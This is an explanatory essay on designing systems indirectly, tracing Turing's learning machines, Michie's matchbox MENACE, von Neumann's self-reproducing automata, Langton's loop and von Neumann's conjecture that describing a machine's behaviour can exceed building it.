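# Designing systems indirectly: can designers predict or understand what results?

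## Designing a system through the procedure that makes it

Indirect design means choosing a procedure that produces a system and letting that procedure determine the system's details. In direct specification, a person states the system's parts and the rules it follows. A clockmaker who cuts each wheel to a drawing specifies a clock directly. A breeder who wants a faster racehorse works indirectly. She chooses which horses to mate, but she does not direct how the fertilised egg grows into a foal. Engineers have made computer programs indirectly since the 1950s, and today's large AI systems are made this way.

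How much such designers know about what they have made depends on whether the knowledge concerns the construction procedure, the product or its behaviour. The construction procedure is everything the designer fixes: the starting state, the rule of change, the data or environment that the changes respond to, and the measure of success. The product is the finished system, including whatever goes on inside it. Its behaviour is what it does in the situations it meets. A person can know one of these without knowing the others. The horse breeder has full records of her pairings and can time the horse on a track, yet she may have no idea which differences in heart or muscle make it fast. A mechanic who strips down an unfamiliar engine learns how it works inside but not how anyone arrived at the design.

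One reason to design a system indirectly is to save labour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered how to write a program that could pass for a human in typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish it, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He preferred to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be short, and then educate it.

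### Four kinds of procedure

Much of the literature describes its systems as automata, which are physical or mathematical machines that pass from state to state by fixed rules. Turing's smallest example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. Two short tables, one for the next position and one for the lamp, describe the machine completely. A digital computer is also an automaton, though Turing put the number of possible states of the computer at Manchester at about 10 to the power 50,000. A designer can specify an automaton directly by writing out its table, but in indirect design something else fills the table in.

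Learning is the most familiar way to design a system through the procedure that makes it. The designer starts with a machine that has adjustable settings and adds a rule that changes them in response to examples or rewards. With examples, the rule compares the machine's output with the wanted output and adjusts the settings to bring the two closer. With rewards, the machine acts without being given the right answer, then receives a signal, and the rule makes the actions that came just before a good signal more likely to recur. Turing noted that this definition doesn't assume the machine has feelings. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed is roughly limited to the number of them applied, so learning by reward alone is slow.

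Artificial evolution works on a population of candidate designs. A program scores each candidate, copies the better ones with random alterations, discards the rest and repeats the process. The designer writes the scoring and the method of alteration but does not design any candidate by hand. Turing compared his plan for a child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature, because a person who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. That advantage depends on understanding the product, which an automatic search does not require.

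In self-organisation, many simple parts respond only to their neighbours, and no part contains a plan of the whole. A clear example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, each updating its state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. Suppose a single row has cells that are each 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. A lone 1 becomes 101, then 10001, then 1010101. When the successive rows are stacked, they form triangles nested inside larger triangles, although nothing in the rule describes triangles.

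A machine can also construct another machine, or a program another program. Programmers routinely use compilers, which translate the text they write into the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Hardly anyone reads those instructions, but the programmer still has good grounds for knowing what the result will do, because a compiler is designed to preserve the meaning of the text. An AI system that writes code from a request in English offers weaker grounds, because the request seldom has one exact meaning to preserve. John von Neumann's project of the late 1940s, as Numerico describes it in *The New Machine*, aimed for an automaton that could build another at least as complex as itself.

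### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function (for instance, replacing a negative total with zero) and sends the answer on. Designers choose the number of units and how they connect. The weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them. Once training ends, the weights and connections determine what the network computes.

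A single unit is enough to show how an adjustment works. Suppose its inputs are 1 and 2, its weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and, for simplicity, it applies no further function. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The right answer in the training data is 1.0, so the output is 0.3 too low and the squared error is 0.09. Raising either weight would reduce the error, but raising the second would reduce it twice as fast because its input is twice as large. The training rule therefore raises the first weight slightly, to 0.53, and the second by twice as much, to 0.16. The output is now 0.85 and the squared error is 0.0225.

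In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The computer then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights. They are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, then trained further, often by reward. People write the adjustment rule and choose the data, but they don't choose the value of any particular weight.

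The method was in use long before it became famous. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, date the first computer simulation of a small neural network to 1954, when Farley and Clark at MIT ran a network in which a program adjusted the connection weights between units. Turing had sketched that research programme in 1948.

### Turing's unorganised machines

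Turing set out the idea in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, but the report wasn't published for twenty years. He imagined many identical units, each in state 0 or 1, kept in step by a central clock. Each unit has two inputs, which are connected at random to other units. At each tick, a unit goes to 0 if both of its inputs were 1 at the previous tick, and to 1 otherwise. He called such machines "unorganised" because the units were wired together without a purpose.

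To make them trainable, Turing placed a small switching device on every connection. In one setting the device inverts the signal, and in the other it sends out a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. An outside agent trains the machine by setting the switches, which Turing described as "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He claimed that with enough units, some setting of the switches would make such a machine do any required job. Copeland and Proudfoot show that this is false for the machines as he defined them, which cannot compute even "one or the other but not both", but that putting two devices in series on each connection fixes the problem. The larger difficulty is that Turing had no algorithm for training these networks, so even the repaired claim is only that a good product exists, with no procedure for finding it.

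Turing did have a procedure for a second design. This machine follows a table of instructions with blanks in it. When it reaches a blank, it picks 0 or 1 at random, enters the digit tentatively, and moves to the state that digit determines. A "pleasure" signal from the trainer makes all tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erases them. After enough training, the table is complete. Numerico contrasts this machine, which the trainer does much to define, with Turing's logical machine of the 1930s, which is defined from the start by its table of instructions. Turing wrote that he had taught one such trainable machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

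In his 1950 paper, Turing wanted the definition of "machine" to include one that works but "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because their method was "largely experimental". He then restricted the definition to digital computers for an unrelated reason: a rule that allowed every technique would also admit a human being grown from a single cell. He returned to the experimental method at the end of the paper, with the child machine. Its teacher, he wrote, would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He used this point against the old objection that machines can do only what people know how to order them to do.

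Turing was right to say only "often". In *How to build a game-learning machine*, the science writer Martin Gardner (1962) made the stronger claim that learning machines quickly reach a point at which the programmer no longer knows what sort of circuit the machine contains. But much of his column is about a learning machine whose workings are all visible.

### A learning machine made of matchboxes

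Donald Michie, a biologist at Edinburgh who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had no easy access to a computer around 1960, so he built his machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and he named it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. In this game, two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a line wins. MENACE always moved first.

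Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, used one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions the opening player can face, and each box had its position drawn on the front. Rotations and mirror images share a box. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304 such positions, or 2,201 if rotations and reflections are counted separately. Each colour of bead in a box stands for a move to one square. The box for the empty board holds four beads of each colour, and the boxes for MENACE's second, third and fourth moves hold three, two and one of each. To get a move, the operator shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the move is given by the colour of the first bead to reach the point of a V-shaped partition at the front.

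If MENACE loses a game, the operator removes the bead that decided each move. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three. Because of symmetry, the opening box needs only three colours (corner, edge and centre), so it starts with twelve beads, and the chance of a corner opening is 4 in 12. One win from the corner raises that chance to 7 in 15, while one loss would instead lower it to 3 in 11. In a fourth-move box, each colour has only one bead, so one loss eliminates the move permanently. Michie wanted this difference because he thought a late move was probably more to blame for a defeat than an early one.

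All four parts of a construction procedure are easy to see here. The stocked boxes are the starting state, the forfeits and bonuses are the rule of change, the opponent is the environment, and the result of the game is the measure of success. Michie also built in some knowledge by merging the symmetrical positions, but he gave no advice on how to play.

The first tournament lasted 220 games over two days. *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) reports that MENACE was opening only in the corner after seventeen games (the magazine version has "17 moves", surely a slip) and drawing consistently after twenty. Michie then tried unsound lines of play to trap it. These worked until the machine could cope with them, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten. A player who makes no mistakes cannot lose at noughts and crosses, so those eight defeats reflect Michie's risky play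 as well as the machine's skill.

Brooks simulated MENACE and could not reproduce that level of success. He suspects that Michie trained the machine on carefully chosen games and then played rather loosely against it. Brooks trained fresh copies for 4,000 games each against three programmed opponents, then switched the learning off and tested every copy against all three. The figures are MENACE's typical percentages of wins, draws and losses.

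| MENACE's training opponent | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against perfect play with 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| Perfect with 25% random moves | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

The boxes, beads and bonuses were the same throughout, but the resulting players were very different. The copy trained on perfect play always draws with a perfect opponent, yet loses 14 games in 100 to an opponent that blunders a quarter of the time. Brooks explains that it never won a game in training, so it learned no winning moves. He was also surprised by the number of beads. The machine starts with 1,720 and after 4,000 games may hold more than 35,000, with as many as 6,500 of one colour in one box.

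Michie had a similar experience when he moved the scheme to a computer, with somewhat different rules for reinforcement. The program could play about a game a second, but in two learning runs against a random opponent, it levelled off before its play became infallible. Although Michie had written every rule in the program, he had to run it to discover this. He attributed the result to reinforcements that were too strong, which gave early luck too much lasting influence on how the program played.

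So knowing the procedure did not let either man predict how the product would play. But anyone can inspect the product completely by tipping out the boxes at any stage and counting the beads. By Brooks's reckoning there are 1,087 separate counts. Dividing one colour's count by the total in its box gives the exact chance of that move in that position, and from these chances one can calculate the probability of any whole game against a given opponent. With a log of past games, one can also explain how every bead came to be there. There is no deeper strategy behind the counts to understand, though some people will feel that an explanation is still missing because nothing in the boxes corresponds to "three in a row", the first thing people tell a child about the game.

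### Hand-written programs that surprise people

Specifying a system directly does not guarantee that people can predict what it will do. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program involved no learning, and Turing had its full text, but he defied anyone who saw only the replies to learn enough from them to predict the reply to an untried number.

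Large programs can surprise even people who have the source code. The kernel of the Linux operating system, the core program that manages a computer's hardware, has tens of millions of lines. People wrote nearly all of them, but no single person has them all in mind. Failures tend to come from combinations that nobody considered. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost within a minute of its launch in June 1996 because its guidance software, reused from the slower Ariane 4, tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in sixteen bits, which was too few for the new rocket's values. Engineers had specified that routine line by line. Turing had already remarked that ordinary programming aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and that programmers can achieve this only "with a struggle".

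Indirectness, size, randomness and opacity are therefore different properties, and a system can have one without the rest. Indirectness depends on what settled the system's details, while opacity depends on who is trying to follow it, so Turing's number program is opaque to a stranger and clear to its author. MENACE is indirect and random but small and open, while an operating system is direct, mostly free of chance, and too big for anyone to hold in mind. Randomness matters least of the four here. Turing pointed out that a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π looks much the same from outside as one that throws dice, and MENACE would be no easier or harder to understand if it used the digits of π.

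A trained neural network is both indirectly designed and very large, but size is only part of the difficulty. Its owners can read the weights in a file as easily as Michie could count beads, but they have no equivalent of the drawing on the front of each box. Michie fixed what each number would be about before the first game, whereas no one assigns a meaning to any weight in a network, before or after training. Two decades after MENACE, in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, separate from making a machine's information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. A learning procedure can meet all the other aims and still produce something its users cannot follow.

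## Von Neumann's machines that build machines

Machine tools seem to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things have had descendants far more complicated than they were. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, treats both statements as obvious and points out that they suggest opposite laws. He presented the puzzle at the University of Illinois in December 1949, in the last of five lectures. If machine tools are the better guide, a designer who hands construction over to a machine can expect only something simpler than the machine, but if living things are, the result might be more capable than the machine.

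Von Neumann died in 1957 without editing the lectures. Arthur Burks, a philosopher who had worked with him on early computers, reconstructed them from a faulty typescript of a lost recording and two sets of notes taken in the audience, so some of the wording is Burks's.

### A threshold of complication

An automaton that builds another must hold a complete description of the product and rules for putting it together. It therefore seems to contain everything the product contains and more. By this argument, each generation must be simpler than the last, until one is too simple to build anything.

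Living things follow the other pattern. Any organism is a wildly improbable arrangement of parts, and von Neumann thought that only reproduction keeps its existence from being a miracle, because a single lucky accident can then lead to many organisms. Evolution goes further, since today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. He considered whether genes might account for this, since a gene may need to carry only a few cues when the organism around it supplies the rest. But evolution began with simple things in lifeless surroundings, with no organism to supply the rest.

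Von Neumann used "complication" for what decreases in one case and increases in the other. He meant the complexity of what an object can do, rather than of the object itself. A heap of gravel has more pieces than a watch but much less complication.

He thought both patterns were correct, but at different sizes. An automaton below a critical size can build only things less complicated than itself, while those above it can build their equals or superiors. With the right arrangement, the process then becomes "explosive", as each automaton produces others more complex than itself. To guess at the critical size, he counted parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. With one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he expected the critical number of parts to be in the millions, though he had no good estimate.

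Von Neumann admitted that these ideas would stay vague until someone defined complication correctly, and he thought nobody could do that before studying some critical examples in detail. He noted that physicists had discussed simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. He meant his self-reproducing automaton as one of these critical examples. A single machine that builds another as complicated as itself refutes the claim that construction always loses complication. It does not show that a sharp threshold exists or where it lies, and he did not prove either.

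### Constructor, copier and controller

A theory of construction must first define what counts as a part. If the parts are whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain, and if they are atoms, the theorist gets caught up in the details of chemistry. In lectures to a small group of friends in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One passes a signal on if either of two inputs arrives, one needs both, one lets a signal through unless another blocks it, and one is a source of signals. The others are a rigid girder, a welder, a cutter and a muscle that shrinks to zero length when stimulated. Unlimited copies of these parts float on a surface around the building machine. When a part touches the machine, the machine identifies it by testing it, for example by checking whether it passes a pulse along, as a signalling part would but a girder would not. Von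 Neumann ignored fuel and energy, and he conceded that taking the parts as given left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

Von Neumann modeled the builder on Turing's result of the 1930s that one "universal" machine can imitate any other computing machine when given a coded description of it. He wanted a machine that would build the thing described instead of imitating it. The description of a machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of girders in which a joint with a side piece represents 1 and a joint without one represents 0. It lists the steps for building X but not what X will do afterwards, which he regarded as a separate and sometimes harder thing to describe.

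The design has three units. The constructor, A, takes any description φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns any φ(X) into two copies. The controller, C, switches the other two on at the right times and can tie things together and cut them loose.

Suppose the combined machine A + B + C receives φ(X). C starts B, so there are now two descriptions. C then starts A, which builds X and uses up one of them. Finally, C attaches the remaining description to X and releases the pair:

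(A + B + C) + φ(X) → (A + B + C) and X + φ(X)

X can be any machine, so it can be A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring is identical to the parent as it was at the start. The parent has used up its own description, but if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

The designer specifies A, B and C so that they work with any description, finishes all three, and only then writes φ(A + B + C). None of the three has to change afterwards, so the design isn't circular, even though the machine works from a description of itself. No unit can reproduce itself alone. C, for example, can only start the other two, tie together what they produce, and cut it loose.

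A real regress would arise if the machine had to contain a description of everything inside it, including the description. That description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. In the code von Neumann used for his later, grid-based version, a machine that fills a rectangle of α by β cells needs a description of at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells would need at least 212, so it could not hold its own description.

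Von Neumann solves this by using the description twice. A follows φ(A + B + C) as instructions, and B copies it as a string of marks without interpreting it. The first use builds the offspring's machinery and the second gives the offspring its own description, so the description only has to cover the machinery. An English sentence can reproduce itself in the same way: *Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same sentence again. Living cells also use their DNA both as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy, although biologists discovered how only after 1953.

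Copying is also what defeats the rule of loss. B has a fixed size, yet it can copy a description of any length.

Von Neumann's machine works from a description instead of inspecting an existing machine and copying that. In 1949, the only reason he gave was that the description is a chain, which is easier to copy than a machine whose parts connect in every direction. A few years later he gave a deeper reason. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it, which can set off other parts and change the machine it is inspecting. A description does not change while the copier reads it. He also suspected that copying without a description would lead to logical paradoxes, but did not prove it. In 1977, the computer scientist Richard Laing published designs for automata that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

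### What the offspring inherits

The machine can also make something besides a copy of itself. Suppose the designer adds any other automaton, F, to the description. Given φ(A + B + C + F), the machine A + B + C builds A + B + C + F and attaches the same description to it, so every later generation also has F. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which reproduces and also causes particular enzymes to be produced.

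He then asked what happens if one element somewhere changes at random.

| Where the change falls | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine fails to reproduce properly |
| In the description of A, B or C | The machine builds an altered offspring, which is sterile |
| In the description of F | The offspring has a modified part, F′, and passes it on |

If a machine's own F changes but its description of F does not, its offspring do not inherit the change, because the description it passes on still specifies the original F.

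Von Neumann also used heritable change to rule out cases like growing crystals, which reproduce themselves under any naive definition but which nobody wants to count. He proposed that self-reproduction should require the ability to undergo mutations that offspring inherit, as well as to make a copy.

F′ need not be simpler than F. The same core of A, B and C can build any F that has a description, so descendants can become more complicated over many generations without any change to the core. The added complication comes from changes to the description. The constructor, A, adds none of it because it only carries out a finished plan, unlike an AI system that helps design its successor. When the changes are random, most of them do harm.

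### The 29-state automaton

It is awkward to describe mathematically how a machine moves, grips and welds parts, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a cellular automaton instead. Von Neumann worked on one from late 1952 until some time in 1953. His grid is endless, and each square cell has 29 possible states and four neighbours, the cells that share a side with it. The rule for updating a cell therefore has to cover 29 to the fifth power, or about 20.5 million, combinations of five cells' states, although a few principles determine the result for all of them.

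Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains the states by what they do. One is blank. Eight make up the ordinary wires, which point in four directions and either carry a pulse or do not, and eight more make up a second set of wires that can erase the ordinary ones. Four belong to junction cells, which pass a pulse on only if pulses arrive from all the ordinary wires pointing at them. The remaining eight are temporary states that a blank cell goes through as a train of pulses turns it into another kind of cell. For instance, the train 10000 turns a blank cell into a wire pointing right, and 1111 turns it into a junction.

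Building in this grid means changing the states of distant cells. The machine's tape gives the position, width and height of the building site and the desired state of every cell in it. A control unit reads the tape and sends pulses down an arm two cells wide. The arm reaches across the site and lays down two rows at a time as it draws back. Each movement of the arm needs at most 47 time steps of pulses. When the last row is in place, the arm delivers a starting pulse to the new machine and withdraws. Everything the arm builds has to remain inactive until that pulse arrives, because a half-built machine that began to work could disrupt its own construction.

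To reproduce itself, the machine uses a tape that holds a description of the constructor. It first follows the description to build a new constructor, then copies the description onto the offspring's tape. The constructor is universal in the sense that it can build any machine that starts out inactive. Burks notes that the grid has configurations that no machine in it can construct.

Von Neumann's manuscript ends before the design of the tape unit is complete. In his preface to von Neumann's book, Burks says that the manuscript contained many errors, that some required considerable redesign, and that they spread because later components reused earlier ones. He could correct all of them, and he completed the machine himself. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento published a working computer version that extended the rule to 32 states. The errors in the manuscript are ordinary ones for direct specification,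 and another person could find them by following the design.

### The general result

The double use of a description also works in computer programs, without girders or grids. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene published what is now called the recursion theorem. It implies that for any computable task that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that task on its own text.

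The proof starts with the text of any program x. Let fix(x) be the text of a new program that runs x with x's own text as the input. A computer can produce fix(x) by simple editing. For any task G, let m be a program that accepts a text x, computes fix(x), and performs G on the result. Let e be fix(m). Running e runs m on m's own text, so it computes fix(m) and performs G on it. Since fix(m) is e, e performs G on its own text.

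In this proof, m appears once as the program that runs and once as the text it works on, just as φ(A + B + C) is used both as instructions and as text to copy. If G is "print this text", e prints itself. If G is "build the machine this text describes and attach the text to it", e reproduces.

The logician John Myhill applied the theorem to construction in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964). Any class of machines that includes a universal constructor and meets some general conditions must have a self-reproducing member, whatever the machines are made of. G need not be exact copying. Myhill described a line of theorem-proving machines in which each builds a successor that can prove everything its parent can and more. Kurt Gödel had shown how to take any sound list of axioms for arithmetic and write a true statement that those axioms cannot prove. Each machine can add such a statement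 to the axioms it gives its successor.

If the theorems a machine can prove are a fair measure of its complication, this is the explosive growth von Neumann had in mind, and it needs no random mutation. The designer's rule fixes what each generation adds, so anyone can write out the axioms of the hundredth machine without building the first ninety-nine.

### Langton's loop

Self-reproduction alone is easy to achieve. Burks gives the example of a grid of two-state cells in which any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1, so a single 1 "reproduces" in its neighbours. To rule out such cases, he required the self-reproducing machine to be a universal computer as well.

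Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, proposed a looser standard for self-reproduction, arguing that the ability to build anything is sufficient but not necessary. He showed a much smaller structure that reproduces without this ability, a loop of 86 cells, each with eight possible states. The loop is a square ring with a short arm, and its description circulates inside the ring as signals instead of being stored on a tape.

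Sayama (1998), in *Self-reproduction of the SR loop*, describes the cycle. As the signals travel round the loop, copies branch off into the arm and move to its tip. Six of the signals make the arm grow, and two more together make it turn left. Because the ring is square, the same signals build each side in turn. After three left turns the tip runs into the arm's own root, the two join into a new ring, and the link with the parent disappears. The process takes 151 steps. The loop still uses the signals in two ways, copying them at the junction and acting on them at the tip.

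Later designers reduced the loop to five cells that reproduce in fifteen steps, and researchers have found self-copying programs that arose without anyone writing them. Von Neumann's much larger guess, in the millions, was for the point at which automata can build others at least as complicated as themselves out of general-purpose parts. Langton's loop builds copies of itself but has no place for an extra part F, and its small size depends on a rule of change that he adapted to loops of this kind. Von Neumann had warned that a theorist can define the problem away by putting too much of the answer into the parts, and a cell that already responds to "grow" and "turn left" contains part of the answer.

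### What von Neumann was trying to solve

Whether the loop improves on the 29-state machine depends on what the machine was for. Burks states the problem as finding a logical organisation sufficient for an automaton to reproduce itself. By that standard, Langton solved it with a far simpler machine. Barry McMullin, who works on artificial life, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that this misstates von Neumann's problem. In his view, von Neumann wanted to know how machines could give rise to more complicated machines in a general and open-ended way, and self-reproduction mattered only as part of the answer.

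On McMullin's reading, von Neumann's achievement was showing that a family of self-reproducing machines exists, ranging from simple to extremely complicated. Its members share the core A + B + C but differ in F, and changes in the description lead from one member to another. Langton's loop belongs to no such family. Burks's requirement of universal computation does not capture the achievement either, because a machine can be capable of universal computation and still be unable to produce more complicated descendants.

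The texts mostly support McMullin. The Illinois lecture begins its discussion of complication with the conflict between machine tools and evolution, and introduces reproduction as a way to resolve it. The last of the five questions in the 1952 manuscript is whether construction can progress from simpler automata to increasingly complicated ones. The book's title emphasizes self-reproduction, but Burks chose that emphasis, explaining in the preface that he considered the model of self-reproduction the high point of the lectures.

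Von Neumann answered only some of the questions he asked. He promised positive answers on construction, universal construction and self-reproduction. On evolution, he said the question itself needed clearer terms, especially a definition of "efficiency", and he left only a few remarks. McMullin accepts that the existence of a path to more complicated machines does not mean that any population would take it. The machines are fragile, and one that breaks whenever something disturbs it is unlikely to last long enough to evolve.

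### Where prediction fails

The designer of the 29-state self-reproducing automaton knows the construction procedure, the product's inner workings and the behaviour that matters, even though a machine does the building. People chose the automaton's rule and starting state, and the purpose of every component is on record. Burks points out that such a grid, once started, has only one possible history. He could also show in advance, by reasoning from the design, that a second machine would appear and what it would be. The automaton is therefore not evidence that machines which build machines escape their designers' understanding.

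That confidence depends on empty surroundings. If a parent tried to build a second offspring on the site of the first, von Neumann expected the first to interfere and cause an "unforeseeable class of malfunctions". He therefore wanted each parent to shift its building site by a rule that would keep all its descendants out of one another's way, and he thought such a rule was not particularly hard to find. Independent machines have no shared rule to keep them apart. If they collide, the grid is still deterministic, so anyone with enough time could follow the collision cell by cell, but a designer can no longer tell from each machine's design how it will end.

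Von Neumann thought these collisions could lead to natural selection. When machines also inherit changes in F, the later population depends on which changes happen and which machines survive, and the original design determines neither. He also suggested giving machines devices that would alter their own descriptions in response to outside stimuli, so that what happened to a parent could affect what its offspring inherited. To predict the offspring, a designer would then need to know both the machine and the history of its surroundings. According to Burks, von Neumann hoped eventually to study evolution in a grid whose rule involved chance, but he died before developing one.

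## When describing what a machine does is harder than building it

The tape in von Neumann's automaton lists the steps for building a machine, but not what the machine will do once it is running. For simple machines, the missing part may be easier to write, since people usually say what a machine is for before they draw it. But von Neumann suggested in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that a very complicated machine may itself be the simplest description of what it does. He gave this lecture in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a conference in Pasadena on the brain and behaviour, and returned to the idea in the second of his Illinois lectures. If he was right, someone could have a complete blueprint of a product and still have no shorter way to describe how it behaves.

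### From one triangle to everything that looks alike

The idea that describing a machine's behaviour can be harder than building the machine grew out of a result that seemed to suggest the opposite. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a simplified nerve cell, called a formal neuron, that is either on or off. It fires after a fixed delay if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs are. They showed that some finite network of these cells can produce any behaviour that a person can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So no one could define something brains do in this way and correctly claim that no machine could do it.

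For small networks, defining what the circuit does is about as easy as drawing its wiring. Von Neumann described to his Illinois audience a circuit with two inputs, a and b, that counts how often a pulse on b follows a pulse on a. Once the count reaches 256, the circuit responds to every pulse on b, whether or not a has fired. The diagram looks intricate, but he said it took no more effort to draw than the sentence defining it took to write.

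A description of how to recognise a triangle can start with three straight lines that meet in pairs, whatever the triangle's size. But people also see a triangle when the sides are curved, or when a drawing shows only the corners or only shading where the inside would be. Each addition lengthens the definition, and von Neumann doubted that the full list would have a clear boundary. Triangles are also a tiny part of geometry, and geometrical likeness is a tiny part of the likenesses people can see. His extreme example was the Rorschach test, in which what people see in an inkblot depends on their whole personality and history.

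Von Neumann estimated that about a fifth of the brain, or some two billion nerve cells, does nothing but judge visual likeness. In 1948 he suggested that the wiring of those cells might be the simplest definition of visual likeness, in which case looking for a shorter one in words would be futile. In Illinois he went further and said that in the complicated parts of logic it is always harder to tell what an object can do than to produce it.

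### Testing the premises

Von Neumann did not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need five claims:

1. A network of formal neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely, and anyone can describe what such a network does.
2. When a machine is simple, a description of its behaviour is shorter than its wiring diagram.
3. A description of visual likeness in words keeps growing as the writer adds cases.
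4. The brain recognises visual likeness with a network of fixed size.
5. Results in logic show that a sufficiently complicated object is shorter than a description of what it does.

The equivalence between descriptions and networks is a theorem about formal neurons. Von Neumann warned that real neurons tire after firing and that nobody knew where the brain kept its memories, so the theorem might leave out something important. He called the second half of the equivalence obvious, and it is, because one can describe what a network does by describing the network and the rule its cells follow. A description of what the network does therefore never has to be longer than that.

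The claim about simple machines depends on what the listener already knows. "Recognise triangles" can be two words long because the listener's brain already recognises triangles. A fair comparison requires a description that spells everything out in terms no richer than the wiring diagram's, and that description loses much of its advantage.

The growing list of triangles is the weakest support for the claim. A table of products never ends either, but the method of long multiplication fits on a page and covers every entry. The endless list shows that listing triangles is a poor way to define them, but it does not rule out a short general rule that nobody has found.

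The brain's fixed size would help the argument only if a list of its wiring were shorter than a definition in words, and a rough calculation makes that doubtful. Identifying one of two billion cells takes 31 binary digits. If every cell had two inputs, a list of the connections would fill about 15,000 volumes of a million characters each. With a thousand inputs per cell, which is closer to real nerve cells, it would fill nearly eight million. Von Neumann said there was no telling whether a definition in words would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number, and the wiring list would already fill thousands or millions.

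In the discussion printed after the lecture, he told the physiologist Ralph Gerard that a plain account of everything the central nervous system outwardly does might take ten or twenty years. In twenty years, one person dictating 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would fill about 3,000 of the same volumes, a fifth of what the smallest wiring list would fill. On those figures, the verbal description is shorter than the wiring list, contrary to the conjecture.

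He expected a network drawn up from such an account by McCulloch and Pitts's method to be too big, perhaps too big to fit into the physical universe. Their method starts from a list of the input patterns that should produce an output, and a device with 300 on-off inputs has more possible patterns than the observable universe has atoms. He thought the real problem was to find out how a network small enough to fit in the skull does everything the brain does.

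### What Gödel thought von Neumann meant

Von Neumann admitted that he was twisting a logical theorem a little. He attributed the theorem to Gödel and stated it as follows: a description of an object is one logical type higher than the object and therefore infinitely longer. Logical types are levels, with individual things at the bottom, then properties of things, then properties of properties. Burks, who edited von Neumann's lectures, knew of no such theorem, so he wrote to Gödel and later printed his letter and Gödel's reply in the book.

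Burks could see why a description might belong to a higher type than its object, but not why it should be longer. He had considered two of Gödel's results, and both seemed to imply the opposite. The first was Gödel's code, which describes each formula by a number. People can sometimes specify that number in fewer symbols than the formula contains, and Gödel's self-referring formula depends on this. The second was a 1936 theorem that a stronger logical system can prove some statements far more briefly than a weaker one, so moving to a higher type can shorten proofs.

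Gödel replied that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess which theorem he meant. He thought it was one that he had stated in lectures at Princeton in 1934 and that the logician Alfred Tarski had published in 1933. It says that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. Otherwise, the language could form a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. Defining truth for such a language therefore requires another language with more abstract terms. Gödel accepted that describing what a mechanism does is sometimes more involved than describing the mechanism, in the sense that it requires more abstract terms. But he said that this implies nothing about the number of symbols needed, and that describing what the mechanism does may well take fewer.

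Gödel then offered an example closer to von Neumann's purpose. Turing's universal machine has a finite table of rules, but Turing proved that no mechanical method can predict everything it will do. If a complete description must let a mechanical method answer any question about the machine's behaviour, the only complete description is an infinite list of what the machine does in every case, even though its table of rules is finite. Gödel wrote that von Neumann's conjecture follows immediately if the universal machine is the extreme case of a pattern that also holds for finite mechanisms.

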